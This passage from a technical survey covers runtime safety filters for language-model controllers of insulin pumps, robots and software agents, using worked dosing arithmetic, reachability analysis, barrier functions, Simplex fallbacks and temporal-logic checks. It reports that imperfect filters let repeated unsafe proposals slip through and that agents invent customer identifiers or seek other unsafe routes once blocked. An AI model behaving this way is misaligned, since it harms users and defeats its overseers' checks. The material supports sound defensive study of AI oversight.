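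A fixed limit replaces a command outside the permitted range with the nearest value inside it. An insulin example, which ignores meals and the body's background need for insulin, shows how little this may achieve. A patient's glucose is 195 mg/dL with 2.5 units of insulin on board. Each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the model proposes 6 more units. A pump with a ceiling of 10 units per dose delivers all 6. A stricter rule caps the total active insulin at 5 units and clips the dose to 2.5. Once all 5 units have acted, the forecast is

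$$195 - 50 \times 5 = -55 .$$

Glucose can't be negative, so the figure means the patient would be in grave danger long before the insulin had finished acting. The cap fails because it is the same at every glucose level. Five active units would be acceptable at 320 mg/dL, where they would lower the patient's glucose to 70.

A state-dependent lockout is a rule that restricts commands based on current measurements. Rodríguez and Sánchez's rules include a maximum speed of 3 on slippery ground and bans on galloping on steep slopes and jumping on a low battery. Their software turns the rules into a filter that changes only commands that would break a rule. They simulated four types of robot, each in 120 runs of 1,000 steps. Violations fell to zero with the filter, from 495 when a person gave the orders and 560 when a second language model did.

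These violations appear to be breaches of the rules the filter enforces. If so, the zero shows that the software works, but not that the rules are enough to keep a robot upright. For the runs with odd orders, Rodríguez and Sánchez count between 17 and 36 instability events per robot type without the filter, but they do not report the count with it. In the same runs, the filter reduced the average speed level from about 11 to 7.

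A shadow simulation avoids the need to foresee each danger. It runs a model of the plant forward to predict the effect of a command before the actuator receives it. In the insulin example, the prediction is the glucose level after all active insulin has acted, and a rule might require it to be at least 70 mg/dL. The largest dose that meets this rule is

$$\frac{195 - 70}{50} - 2.5 = 0 .$$

The insulin already on board will bring the patient down to 70 without any more, so the filter reduces the 6 units to nothing.

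For this simplified patient, we can also prove that the forecast rule keeps glucose from ever falling below 70. Let $g$ be glucose, $i$ the insulin on board, and $b = g - 50i$ the forecast. When a unit of insulin acts, $g$ falls by 50 and $i$ falls by 1, so $b$ stays the same. Only a new dose lowers $b$, and the filter never allows a dose that would take $b$ below 70. Since $i$ can't be negative, $g$ is always at least $b$, so it never falls below 70 either. The proof also covers a long run of small doses, because $b$ accounts for all the insulin that has not yet acted.

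But a real patient's response to insulin varies. If each unit lowered glucose by 60 instead of 50, the 2.5 units already in the body would take the patient to 45 mg/dL instead of the 70 the simulation predicted. No command to the pump could then prevent the fall. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that an insulin controller cannot counteract an excessive dose, and that the most it can do for safety is switch off the pump.

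A filter that accounted for this patient would have had to intervene earlier. If the engineer expects a unit of insulin to lower glucose by 40 to 60 mg/dL, the proof works with $b = g - 60i$, because a weaker effect can only raise this new $b$. At 195 mg/dL, the rule permits about 2.1 active units, so the patient with 2.5 active units is already outside the invariant set.

### Every possible future of a robot

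Worst-case arithmetic is easy when a single number describes the danger. But a robot's position depends on its speed, heading, wheel slip and other factors, so a filter has to compute the reachable set, meaning everywhere the robot could end up given the proposed commands and the disturbances. If that set touches an obstacle, the plan might cause a collision.

In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) apply this to robots that GPT-4o steers. They simulated a small wheeled robot, TurtleBot3, among cubic obstacles and in a furnished house, and ran a small physical car, JetRacer, in a laboratory. GPT-4o receives the robot's position and heading, laser distance readings and the distance to the goal. It replies with speeds and turning rates for the next three steps for TurtleBot3 and the next five for JetRacer.

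The filter doesn't use equations for the robot's motion. Hafez and colleagues first drove each robot through 600 steps in an empty space and recorded how it responded to commands. From these data, the filter estimates the reachable set one step at a time. In simplified notation,

$$\hat{R}_{j+1} = M_j(\hat{R}_j, u_j) + W + Z_{\text{fit}} + Z_{\text{gap}} .$$

Here $\hat{R}_j$ is the estimated reachable set at step $j$, and $M_j$ is a linear approximation of the robot's motion that the filter fits to the data. The other terms make the set larger. $W$ accounts for random disturbances, $Z_{\text{fit}}$ for the mismatch between the approximation and the recorded motions, and $Z_{\text{gap}}$ for whatever the robot might do in conditions between the recorded ones. The resulting set should contain every position the robot could reach, along with some it couldn't.

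When the set overlaps an obstacle, the filter adjusts the speeds in small steps to move the set away, then checks the new plan. If it finds no safe plan in time, the robot continues with the previous one. Safety follows by induction because every approved plan ends with the robot stopped. The robot starts at rest, where it can safely remain. At each later step, it has either a newly approved plan or the rest of an old one, and both end in a safe stop.

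The check took 0.04 seconds with three obstacles and a three-step plan, and 0.22 seconds with five obstacles and a ten-step plan. Hafez and colleagues report no collisions in any of the six TurtleBot3 configurations they timed. The robot could pass within 0.1 metres of an obstacle, whereas a filter that looked only one step ahead needed 0.5 metres and still failed to prevent some collisions. The JetRacer also reached its goal without hitting anything. But Hafez and colleagues don't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the collision rate.

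The theorem assumes that obstacles don't move, that the robot senses all of them instantly, and that it can always brake to a stop within a fixed number of steps. It also assumes that the 600 recorded steps are enough. The filter calculates $Z_{\text{gap}}$ using the fastest rate at which the robot's response can change as conditions change. Hafez and colleagues estimate this rate from the recorded data, and the estimate can be too low if the fastest change occurs between two recorded points.

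The filter didn't make GPT-4o drive well either. In the experiments, the model tended to propose a speed of zero, so the prompt required at least 0.1 metres per second. Some prompt wordings kept it from finding any plan.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function condenses the invariant set into a single number. An engineer chooses a function $h$ that is positive or zero in safe states and negative elsewhere, so $h(x)$ measures how much safety margin remains. The filter then finds the command nearest to the model's proposal $\hat{a}$ that doesn't use up the margin too quickly:

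$$\min_u \ \|u - \hat{a}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_{k+1}) \geq (1-\gamma)\, h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \leq 1 .$$

If this condition holds at every step, then

$$h(x_k) \;\geq\; (1-\gamma)^k\, h(x_0) \;\geq\; 0 ,$$

so a plant that starts in a safe state remains in one.

The parameter $\gamma$ is the share of the remaining margin that one command may use. According to *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a value of 1 gives a plain invariance check, while a value near 0 gives a filter that intervenes early and gently. Suppose the water tank has an adjustable valve that can raise the level by 0 to 2 cm a minute, and that the gauge has no error. With $h = 98 - \text{level}$, the condition limits the rise to $\gamma h$. If $\gamma$ is 1, the valve may stay fully open until the level reaches 96 cm. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the limit is already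 1 cm a minute at 88 cm, where the margin is 10 cm, and it shrinks as the tank fills.

The guarantee depends on finding an $h$ for which every safe state has at least one available command that satisfies the condition. For the car near the wall, the distance to the wall is unsuitable because at 100 miles an hour no command satisfies the condition. Braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. The distance to the wall minus the braking distance works better, because it becomes negative as soon as the car can no longer stop in time. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes extended barrier functions for this kind of delay, which is common in robots. It also explains that engineers can allow for disturbances and an inaccurate plant model by tightening the condition, provided they know a bound on both.

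Engineers can rarely derive $h$ by hand for complicated plants, and one solution is to start from an invariant set that they have already computed. Finding the nearest safe command can also be slow. *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that the optimisation may be nonconvex. A search can then get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one, and the filter can fall behind the plant. For some commands, "nearest" has no clear meaning, as when a reactor must either heat or cool and cannot use a setting half-way between them.

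### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

An engineer can prepare one source of safe commands in advance instead of searching for a safe command at every step. The Simplex architecture does this by pairing an untrusted, high-performance controller with a fallback controller that is simple enough to verify. As Phan and colleagues explain, switching depends on the fallback controller's recoverable region, the set of states from which it can keep the plant safe. At each step, a decision module predicts where the proposed command would take the plant. If the plant would still be in the recoverable region, the command goes through. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over while the plant is still in that region. The recoverable region is an invariant set, so the earlier proof applies.

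Phan and colleagues use the example of a simulated rover whose fallback is to brake as hard as possible. At speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a$, the rover needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, which is 0.2 metres at its top speed of 0.8 m/s and a deceleration of 1.6 m/s². They add a safety distance of 0.2 metres and another centimetre for obstacles that protrude between two sensor beams. So at top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs.

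In the original design, the fallback controller then stays in charge permanently. Phan and colleagues instead return control to the untrusted controller once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The gap between the two thresholds prevents the controllers from swapping at every step. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that alternating between two controllers can make a plant unstable even if each works well alone.

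For a simulated artificial pancreas, the fallback is to switch off the insulin pump. A state counts as recoverable if glucose would then stay above 4 mmol/L, or about 72 mg/dL. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained a neural network, and on its own it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After they retrained it using its rejected commands, it never did so in the same tests. A hospital or pump maker that rents a language model from a supplier may not be able to retrain it this way. Switching off the pump also protects only against low glucose, and glucose can continue to rise.

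Many plants have no verified fallback controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that uses an unverified one and checks its commands during operation. At each step, the untrusted controller proposes a command, and the fallback controller, which may also be faulty, extends it into a sequence that should end in a safe state, such as a car parked at the roadside. If a decision module finds that the plant would remain safe throughout the sequence and indefinitely afterwards, it stores the sequence and sends the first command. Otherwise, it sends the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

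The proof requires a safe command sequence at the start and a decision module that never accepts an unsafe one. The module then always holds a safe sequence, because it replaces the stored one only with another that has passed the check. The proof would still hold if both controllers were language models. It also covers a model that stops responding, since the module continues with the stored sequence. In a simulation of F-16s steered by neural networks, two aircraft collided without the architecture, while 15 aircraft using it crossed a circle and kept 1,500 feet apart.

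A decision module could satisfy the safety theorem by rejecting every new sequence, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second result, called transparency. It says that the untrusted controller's commands always go through if three conditions hold: each command leads to a state from which a safe sequence exists, the second controller always finds such a sequence, and the module accepts every safe sequence. Real components won't fully meet the last two conditions, and how far they fall short determines how many good commands the filter blocks. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three designs that rely on a backup controller and similarly compares them by the states in which each filter leaves the proposed command unchanged.

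The decision module must also keep working when the model's software fails. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network and the safety functions on the same chip but in two isolated compartments, each with its own operating system. The safety compartment controls the sensors and actuators, and it can switch to the fallback controller if the network misses a deadline. They tested this design on an inverted pendulum and a rover. A language model on a supplier's server already runs on separate hardware, but the connection to it can fail or slow down, so the safety functions need to run locally.

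### After a rejection

The invariance proof holds for any command in $K(x)$, so safety alone doesn't determine which one the filter should send. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shielding, which changes or refuses individual commands, from switching, which gives control to a verified controller. It suggests that shielding may be enough for a local violation, while a more serious failure may call for a switch. A filter can clip the command, ask the model to try again, hold the previous command, or hand control to a fallback controller or a person.

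Clipping keeps as much of the proposal as safety permits, which makes sense if the model is roughly right. If the model has hallucinated, the nearest safe command may be one of the worst safe options. Suppose a patient has a glucose level of 170 mg/dL and one unit of insulin on board, so the forecast is 120. The model proposes 6 units. The forecast rule would clip this to one unit, which lowers the forecast to 70, the edge of the safe set. Delivering nothing would leave it at 120. Both doses are admissible, but a proposal of six times the safe maximum suggests that something is wrong with the model's reasoning, so zero is the more sensible dose.

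If the model repeats such proposals, clipping will hold the patient at the edge of the safe range, where a small error in the assumed insulin response does the most harm. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) raises a related objection to the standard barrier filter, which makes the smallest correction now without accounting for the later corrections it will require.

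A retry gives the model a chance to correct itself, especially if the filter reports which rule the command broke. In the four-legged robot simulations, Rodríguez and Sánchez had another language model explain each correction to the model planning the route. This reduced repeated unsafe proposals by about 59 per cent, from an average of 42 to 17 per robot type. The filter was still needed to catch the remaining ones.

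Letting the model retry after a rejected command takes time and gives it more chances to get a dangerous command past an imperfect filter. Suppose the filter misses 5 per cent of dangerous commands, and the model has misread the situation so badly that every command it proposes is dangerous. If the misses are independent, the chance that a command gets through within three attempts is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14 per cent. Filters that rely on a rough forecast have this weakness, but a valid proof rules it out for the dangers the filter's specification covers.

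Holding the previous command is reasonable for a reactor's target temperature, which can often stay the same for a few more minutes. It would be a serious mistake for a pump that had just delivered 3 units, because repeating the command would deliver another 3. The robots in Hafez and colleagues' study can safely continue an old plan because the filter has already checked the whole plan.

Handing control to a person works only if the plant stays safe until that person acts. In the F-16 incident, an instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and ordered the student to recover. The instructor was giving the order for the third time when the automatic system pulled the student's aircraft up.

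### How many wrong commands get through

A rejected command leaves a record that something went wrong, but a wrong command that passes the filter may leave no trace until the plant responds. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) proposes a way to measure such silent failures in language models that operate computers. An action can succeed, fail cleanly because the check refuses it or it has no effect, or fail silently by doing something other than intended without raising an error. The safety measure is the share of silent failures among the actions that the check admits.

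To count silent failures, Althoubi specifies the correct result of each action before running it. One test uses 9,930 typed commands for 482 programs, and he deliberately made four-fifths of the commands invalid. The full check catches 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands but refuses 10 per cent of the valid ones. A simpler version tests only whether the command is grammatical and the program exists. It never refuses a valid command, but it catches only half of the invalid ones.

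Even with a fixed detection rate, the share of admitted commands that are invalid depends on how often the model makes mistakes. If one command in 20 is invalid, about one in every 400 commands admitted by the full check would be invalid. If half are invalid, about one in 22 admitted commands would be. Some of these would produce an error message when run, so not all would fail silently.

The other test, which covers 640 edits to program files, shows how much the form of a command matters. When an edit identifies its target by line number and the file has since shifted by one line, the edit silently corrupts the file in 99.1 per cent of cases. An edit that quotes the text it should replace fails cleanly if that text is missing. Althoubi's strictest method, which rejects any edit with an ambiguous target, produced one silent failure in 8,320 trials. But it completed only 51 per cent of single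 edits to files that had changed, compared with 98 per cent for a more permissive method.

These figures don't apply to insulin pumps or reactors. Althoubi created the errors artificially, and a small sample of real model output, 42 commands and 9 edits, contained none. The check also tests only whether an action does what it literally specifies, not whether it was the right action.

The finding about form does suggest a simple precaution for control loops. "Open the valve another 10 per cent" resembles an edit by line number, because its effect depends on a valve position that may have changed since the model read it. "Move the valve from 40 to 50 per cent" includes the position the model assumed, so a filter can refuse the command if the valve is actually at 60. An insulin controller could likewise require the model to state the glucose reading behind each dose, then check that reading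 against the sensor. This would catch some commands based on invented readings, even when the dose is within the safe range.

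## Checking sequences of actions

A series of commands can do harm even when the filter passes each one (the class 5 error). Suppose the level in the water tank is 60 cm and the filter only limits each command to opening the inlet for at most a minute, which raises the level by up to 2 cm. A model that proposes "open" every minute never exceeds this limit, but after 20 commands the water can reach the brim, and the 21st identical command then makes the tank overflow. The evidence from process plants includes trips (automatic shutdowns) that similarly followed a series of admissible actions.

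The rule with the 95 cm cut-off, which keeps the tank in an invariant set, allows 18 of these commands and blocks the 19th, because the gauge then reads 96 cm. The rule works without counting commands because the level already reflects the effect of all the earlier ones, just as insulin on board reflects earlier doses.

Some hazards depend on past events that the current measurements don't show. Suppose the tank holds drinking water and a worker cleans it with a caustic solution. The model must then rinse the tank before refilling it, but the gauge reads the same for an empty tank whether or not it has been rinsed. An engineer can add a yes-or-no variable to the state, "rinsed since the last cleaning", and define the invariant set over the level and this variable together. When there are many such rules, working out by hand what the filter has to store becomes error-prone, but software can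 do it if the rules are written in temporal logic.

### Rules about order and time

A formula in linear temporal logic is true or false of a whole sequence of states. It combines ordinary statements about one moment with operators for time: **G** (always), **F** (eventually), **X** (at the next step) and **U** (until). Three examples:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{overflow}$$

"At every step, the tank is not overflowing."

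$$\neg\,\text{inlet open}\ \ \mathbf{U}\ \ \text{rinsed}$$

"The inlet stays shut until the rinse is complete."

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{pedestrian} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\neg\,\text{drive})$$

"Whenever a pedestrian is in view, the robot does not drive at the next step."

The second formula is slightly stronger than it sounds, because the standard definition of "until" requires the awaited event to happen. A harmless plan that neither rinses nor fills the tank therefore breaks the rule. Xu and colleagues use the same operator in SafePilot for the request "You should have been to C and D before you go to G". A route that avoids all three cities violates the formula even though it satisfies the request.

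Filters can enforce only some of the rules that temporal logic can express. A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "The tank never overflows" is a safety property. "The tank is eventually full" ($\mathbf{F}\,\text{full}$) is not, because however long the tank has stood empty, it could still fill later. A filter can therefore never detect a violation of that rule, which is one reason why failure to act, a class 4 error, is so hard to catch. Adding a deadline, such as "full within 60 minutes", turns the rule into a safety property, but the engineer then has to know how soon the tank should be full.

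### From plan to counterexample

When a model writes a complete plan in advance, software can check every way the plan might unfold. Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, did this for several mobile robots. For an outdoor robot, they gave GPT-4o-mini a list of the robot's functions (look for a pedestrian, drive, stop) and asked for a program that turns right at an intersection. Two runs produced different programs.

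The first step is to turn the program into an automaton, a diagram with a finite number of states and arrows between them. Each state is a point in the program, and each arrow is labeled with the condition under which the program follows it. A second diagram represents the robot's surroundings, with one state for each combination of facts the robot can sense. Arrows run from every state to every state, so a pedestrian may appear or vanish at any moment.

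Software then combines the two diagrams into a product, in which each state pairs a point in the program with a condition of the surroundings. The product contains every run that the program could produce. It grows quickly because each sensed fact doubles the number of possible conditions, so twenty facts give more than a million.

Finally, a model checker follows the rule through the product. For the pedestrian rule, it has to remember one thing, namely whether a pedestrian was in view at the previous step. If any path leads to a "drive" command while the answer is yes, the plan fails, and the model checker returns that path as a counterexample. One of the two programs stops for a pedestrian and then drives on without looking again. In simplified form, its counterexample is:

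| Step | Pedestrian in view | Robot's command | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | None yet | No driving at step 2 |
| 2 | Yes, a second person | Stop | No driving at step 3 |
| 3 | No | Drive | Violation |

A test drive would reveal this fault only if a second pedestrian arrived just after the robot stopped. The other program checks again before driving, and it passes.

Yang and colleagues return the counterexample to the user, who can add examples to the prompt. They also retrained the model on 100 plans that had passed the check, which raised the probability of a compliant driving plan by over 50 per cent, to nearly 100 per cent. A single worked example in the prompt did about as well. On tasks for other robots, the average improvement was 30 per cent. Retraining reduces the number of rejected plans, but the safety guarantee still comes from the model checker.

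In SafePilot, a language model translates the user's rules into formulas, and a human expert reviews them. The model then writes a plan, and standard verification software checks it. If the plan fails, SafePilot adds the counterexample to the next prompt, identifying the faulty step and the rule it broke. In one example, a driver has to reach cities F and G, and must visit C and D before G. The model's first route has five moves and misses D. After the feedback, it proposes an eleven-move route through D that passes the check.

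The model rewrites the whole plan each time. Xu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for keeping the verified steps and continuing from there, because those steps can lead to a position with no permitted route to the goal. For difficult tasks, SafePilot also splits the goal into parts and plans each separately.

Xu and colleagues tested SafePilot on 50 problems in which a robot arm restacks 5 to 13 blocks, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, and on 50 route-planning problems with 7 to 15 cities, using GPT-4o. They allowed up to 20 attempts in the block tests. They published the success rates as bar charts without percentages, so only the ranking is clear. SafePilot did best in both sets. A single attempt almost never produced a valid plan when there were many blocks. Telling the model which step was wrong worked noticeably better than telling it only that the plan was invalid. Even SafePilot's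 success rate fell as the number of blocks rose.

Every plan that SafePilot returns satisfies the formulas, but it may not return one. A robot arm stacking blocks can wait while the model makes twenty attempts, but an insulin pump or a reactor needs a fallback controller in the meantime.

### Joining verified plans

Checking long plans takes a lot of computation, so Yang and colleagues looked for a way to verify short plans once and then chain them together. They state in the abstract that a chain of verified plans is itself safe, but their theorem also requires that moving from the end of one plan to the start of the next never turns an acceptable history into a violation. Without that condition, one plan could end with a pedestrian in view and the next could begin by driving off.

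Even with the condition, the theorem doesn't hold for every safety property. For example, suppose the rule is "deliver at most one dose before the next meal" and two plans each wait, deliver one dose, and wait again. Each plan obeys the rule, and the join looks harmless because nothing happens on either side of it, but the chain delivers two doses. The proof checks the first plan, the join and the second plan separately, which is enough for rules that compare one step with the next. All the rules that Yang and colleagues tested are of this kind. For rules that depend on earlier steps, a checker has to carry a record of those steps from one plan into the next, as the insulin-on-board term does in a forecast.

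### Before execution or during it

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), covers 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents, which choose and carry out actions in several steps. Fifteen of the studies check plans before execution and eight check actions during execution. Checking before execution can cover the whole plan while there is still time to change it, but the plan must be complete. A runtime monitor doesn't need a complete plan because it checks each action as it comes up, but Dantas and colleagues point out that it cannot check actions the model has not yet generated.

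Feedback control usually requires checking commands one at a time, because the right dose at nine o'clock depends on a glucose reading that isn't available at eight. A monitor that checks this way can admit a command that leaves no safe way to continue. A filter with an invariant set avoids this by admitting only commands that leave a safe continuation, but it needs a model of the controlled system, which most monitors for software agents lack.

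Without such foresight, a monitor may act too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot puts water on to boil, then goes to fetch a parcel. Neither action breaks the rule, but if the robot is three minutes' walk from the kitchen nine minutes after leaving, it can no longer get back in time.

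Their monitor estimates the danger in advance. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as "stove on" and "robot in kitchen", and counts how often one situation followed another in logs of earlier runs. In their example, the stove went from off to on in 31 of 184 recorded transitions, or about 17 per cent. The monitor builds a Markov chain from these frequencies and uses it to calculate the probability that the robot will stay safe. It intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

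In household tasks, asking the model to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent compared with no monitoring, and the robot still completed 80.4 per cent as many tasks. Stopping the robot instead cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60 per cent but left more tasks unfinished. These are substantial improvements, but asking the model to reconsider still left about a third of the unsafe behaviour. The chain also describes how one agent tends to behave, so if a new language model leaves the stove unattended more often, the old frequencies will understate the danger.

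### A risk limit learned from logs

Baheri and Wei (2026) avoid this dependence on one model in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*. They also reduce situations to yes-or-no facts and learn from logs, but they estimate how the environment responds to each action and make no assumption about which action the model will choose. Their filter caps the probability of an unsafe outcome within a task of limited length.

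The calculation works backwards from the end of the task. Let $\bar V_j(s)$ be an upper limit on the probability of harm when the system is in state $s$ and has $j$ steps left. With no steps left, it is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. For any other state,

$$\bar V_j(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \ \max_{q \in C(s,a)} \ \sum_{s'} q(s')\, \bar V_{j-1}(s') .$$

Here $D(s)$ is the set of actions that the filter permits in state $s$, and $C(s,a)$ is the set of outcome probabilities for action $a$ that are consistent with the logs. The formula therefore uses the worst action in $D(s)$ and the worst outcome probabilities in $C(s,a)$. The software that builds the filter starts by permitting every action, then removes actions until the limit for the whole task is no higher than a chosen value.

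The size of $C(s,a)$ depends on how much data there is. Its radius is

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} \ln \frac{(2^m - 2)\,R}{\delta}} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of logged trials used, $m$ the number of possible outcomes, $R$ the number of state-action pairs with an uncertain outcome, and $\delta$ the accepted probability that the logs are misleading. Suppose $R = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$, and an action has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful. If all 1,000 logged trials ended well, $\beta$ is about 0.11, and the calculation still allows for a 5.5 per cent chance of harm (half of $\beta$). Making that figure ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many trials. An action that never appears in the logs gets no benefit of the doubt, so the filter blocks it if it could lead to harm.

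The resulting certificate says that, with confidence $1 - \delta$, any controller behind the filter causes harm within $T$ steps with probability at most $\bar V_T(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. An operator can replace the language model without repeating the calculation. The certificate rests on five assumptions:

1. The yes-or-no facts capture everything in the history that affects what happens next.
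2. Harm is permanent, so the system never leaves an unsafe state.
3. In every state that is not yet unsafe, a "halt" action ends the task safely.
4. The response to an action doesn't depend on which model chose it.
5. Engineers know every possible outcome of each action, though not its probability.

The third assumption is the hardest to meet in a physical plant. A software agent can stop before it deletes a file, and nothing more happens. The patient with a glucose level of 195 mg/dL and too much insulin on board is not yet in danger, but their glucose will keep falling after the pump stops, so an engineer would have to count that state as already unsafe. The first assumption is also hard to meet, since a few yes-or-no facts rarely describe a continuous process well enough. Baheri and Wei offer a statistical test for it, which detected the problem when they deliberately left out an important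 fact. They stress that the test can show that a set of facts is inadequate but cannot prove that it is adequate.

Their first tests used a simulated grid with a hazardous block in the middle, where the true probabilities are known. From 12,000 logged runs, the method certified a risk of at most 7.2 per cent over 16 steps, while the true worst case was 0.9 per cent. They repeated this with 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed below the certified limit every time. The method was so cautious that its filter for the 12,000 runs forbade about half of all state-action pairs.

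The second test environment was a simulated file system in which an agent could destroy protected data. The logs came from a well-behaved scripted agent and contained no disasters. A simpler method, which treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities, therefore certified zero risk. An adversarial controller then did harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter stopped that controller while forbidding only 4.2 per cent of state-action pairs.

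They then put the same filter in front of the scripted agent and six configurations of Qwen2.5, a family of small open language models. Without the filter, the seven controllers caused harm in between 0 and 84.7 per cent of episodes. With it, none of them caused harm in 1,050 episodes, 150 for each controller. For any one controller, zero harmful episodes in 150 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

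The filter's effect on task completion varied with the model. The largest model completed 55.3 per cent of its tasks with or without the filter. A medium-sized model improved from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent, because after the filter blocked a command, the model went back to get a confirmation it had skipped. At its most predictable setting, the smallest model began every episode with a forbidden command, never completed a task, and always halted safely. For that model, the filter met the first of the three claims (no dangerous command) but did not help with the second (no wrong command).

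A limit per task also gives little assurance about long-running control. If an insulin controller made 288 decisions a day and was certified to have at most a 7.2 per cent chance of an unsafe outcome in every 16 decisions, the limit would allow more than one unsafe outcome a day on average.

### What blocking does to the task

In a study of software agents that handle customer requests, a verifier intercepted 94 per cent of non-compliant actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely. Dantas and colleagues, who consider this the most consequential finding in their review, conclude that blocking individual actions is not enough because the agents look for other unsafe routes.

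The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), supports a narrower conclusion. It used two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated airline and retail requests. The verifier was the same language model with the company's rules in its prompt, not a formal check. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal went through anyway, but this happened in only 28 episodes. The table gives percentages of all tasks, first without the verifier and then with it.

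| Model and domain | Completed, without / with | Completed safely, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 23.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 21.5 | 0.0 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 25.3 | 0.7 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 5.5 | 2.6 / 2.9 |

The safe success rate (SSR) was close to zero without a verifier, and adding one did not lower it in any of the four settings. The review nevertheless lists "Enforcement reduces SSR" among its principal claims. The table shows that this verifier did little to make the agents' work safer, and that agents with it processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

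The 94 per cent figure is also less reliable than it looks. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, and Sah and colleagues describe it once as a share of non-compliant proposals and once as a share of episodes. The first description is hard to reconcile with their audit, which found invented identifiers in 93.7 per cent of that model's retail episodes, unless the audit also counted attempts the verifier had blocked.

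Those invented identifiers are class 6 errors. In one episode without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated database accepted the lookup, and the agent completed the task. A verifier that reads only text has difficulty telling an invented identifier from a real one. Sah and colleagues recommend conventional code that tracks where each identifier came from, which is the same precaution as checking a stated glucose reading against the sensor.

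Enforcement can also help an agent finish its task. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that steers the model towards a permitted action as it writes its reply. On retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7 to 100 per cent and its task score from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. Like the medium-sized Qwen model, GPT-5 had a permitted action it could take instead.

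The evidence for all these figures is weak. The review rates its claims with GRADE, a scheme from medicine, and gives the lowest rating, "Very Low", to seven of its nine principal claims, including those about ProbGuard and the verifier tax. That rating means the true value is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. A single reviewer selected the 38 studies, and a repeat search in September 2026 found ten apparently eligible studies that the original search had missed, including SafePilot. The review also warns that a proof is only as good as the rules it relies on, and cites a benchmark on which at most 34.2 per cent of machine translations into a formal planning language preserved the original meaning.

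Software agents resemble physical controllers in that each action changes the situation for the next one and some actions are irreversible. But delay is more dangerous in a physical system, because a patient's glucose keeps changing while a verifier rejects three proposals in a row, whereas a customer's booking does not. A physical system's filter can also often calculate a safe command by itself, while a customer-service verifier cannot supply a passport number that the customer has not given. The success rates of software agents are therefore weak evidence about insulin pumps or reactors. A closer comparison is Corsi and colleagues' simulated robots, where filtering lowered the share of completed tasks by at most 12 percentage points.

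## What the guarantee assumes: the rules, the measurements, the plant model and the timing

The proofs described so far depend on assumptions about the rules the filter enforces, the measurements it reads, the plant model it uses to predict, and the timing of the check. In practice, any of these assumptions can be wrong.

### The rules

A filter enforces the formula it receives. If the formula doesn't express what the engineer meant, the proof is still valid, but for a different property. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance, because the software reports no violation for an unsafe plan.

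Such errors are common when a language model writes the formula. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) had models translate English descriptions of planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, into a formal planning language. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1 per cent had valid syntax and 94.4 per cent described a problem that a planning program could solve, but only 24.8 per cent described the right problem. About seven in ten would therefore have produced a working plan for the wrong task, and a test that checks only whether a planner can find a solution would count them as successes. Zuo and colleagues instead turn each translation into a graph of objects and relations, add any facts that the goal implies, and compare the result with a reference, so a translation that words the same problem differently still passes. The maximum of 34.2 per cent that Dantas and colleagues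 cite comes from the same benchmark, for the best model with extra training on the task.

Requirements from real control systems are in some ways harder to translate than puzzles, because their sentences are longer and nest one condition inside another. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one for tracking the Sun and one for managing the thrusters. GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of them (43.8 per cent) into temporal logic. It identified 98.5 per cent of the individual facts, such as "GPS signal restored", but made most of its errors when combining them.

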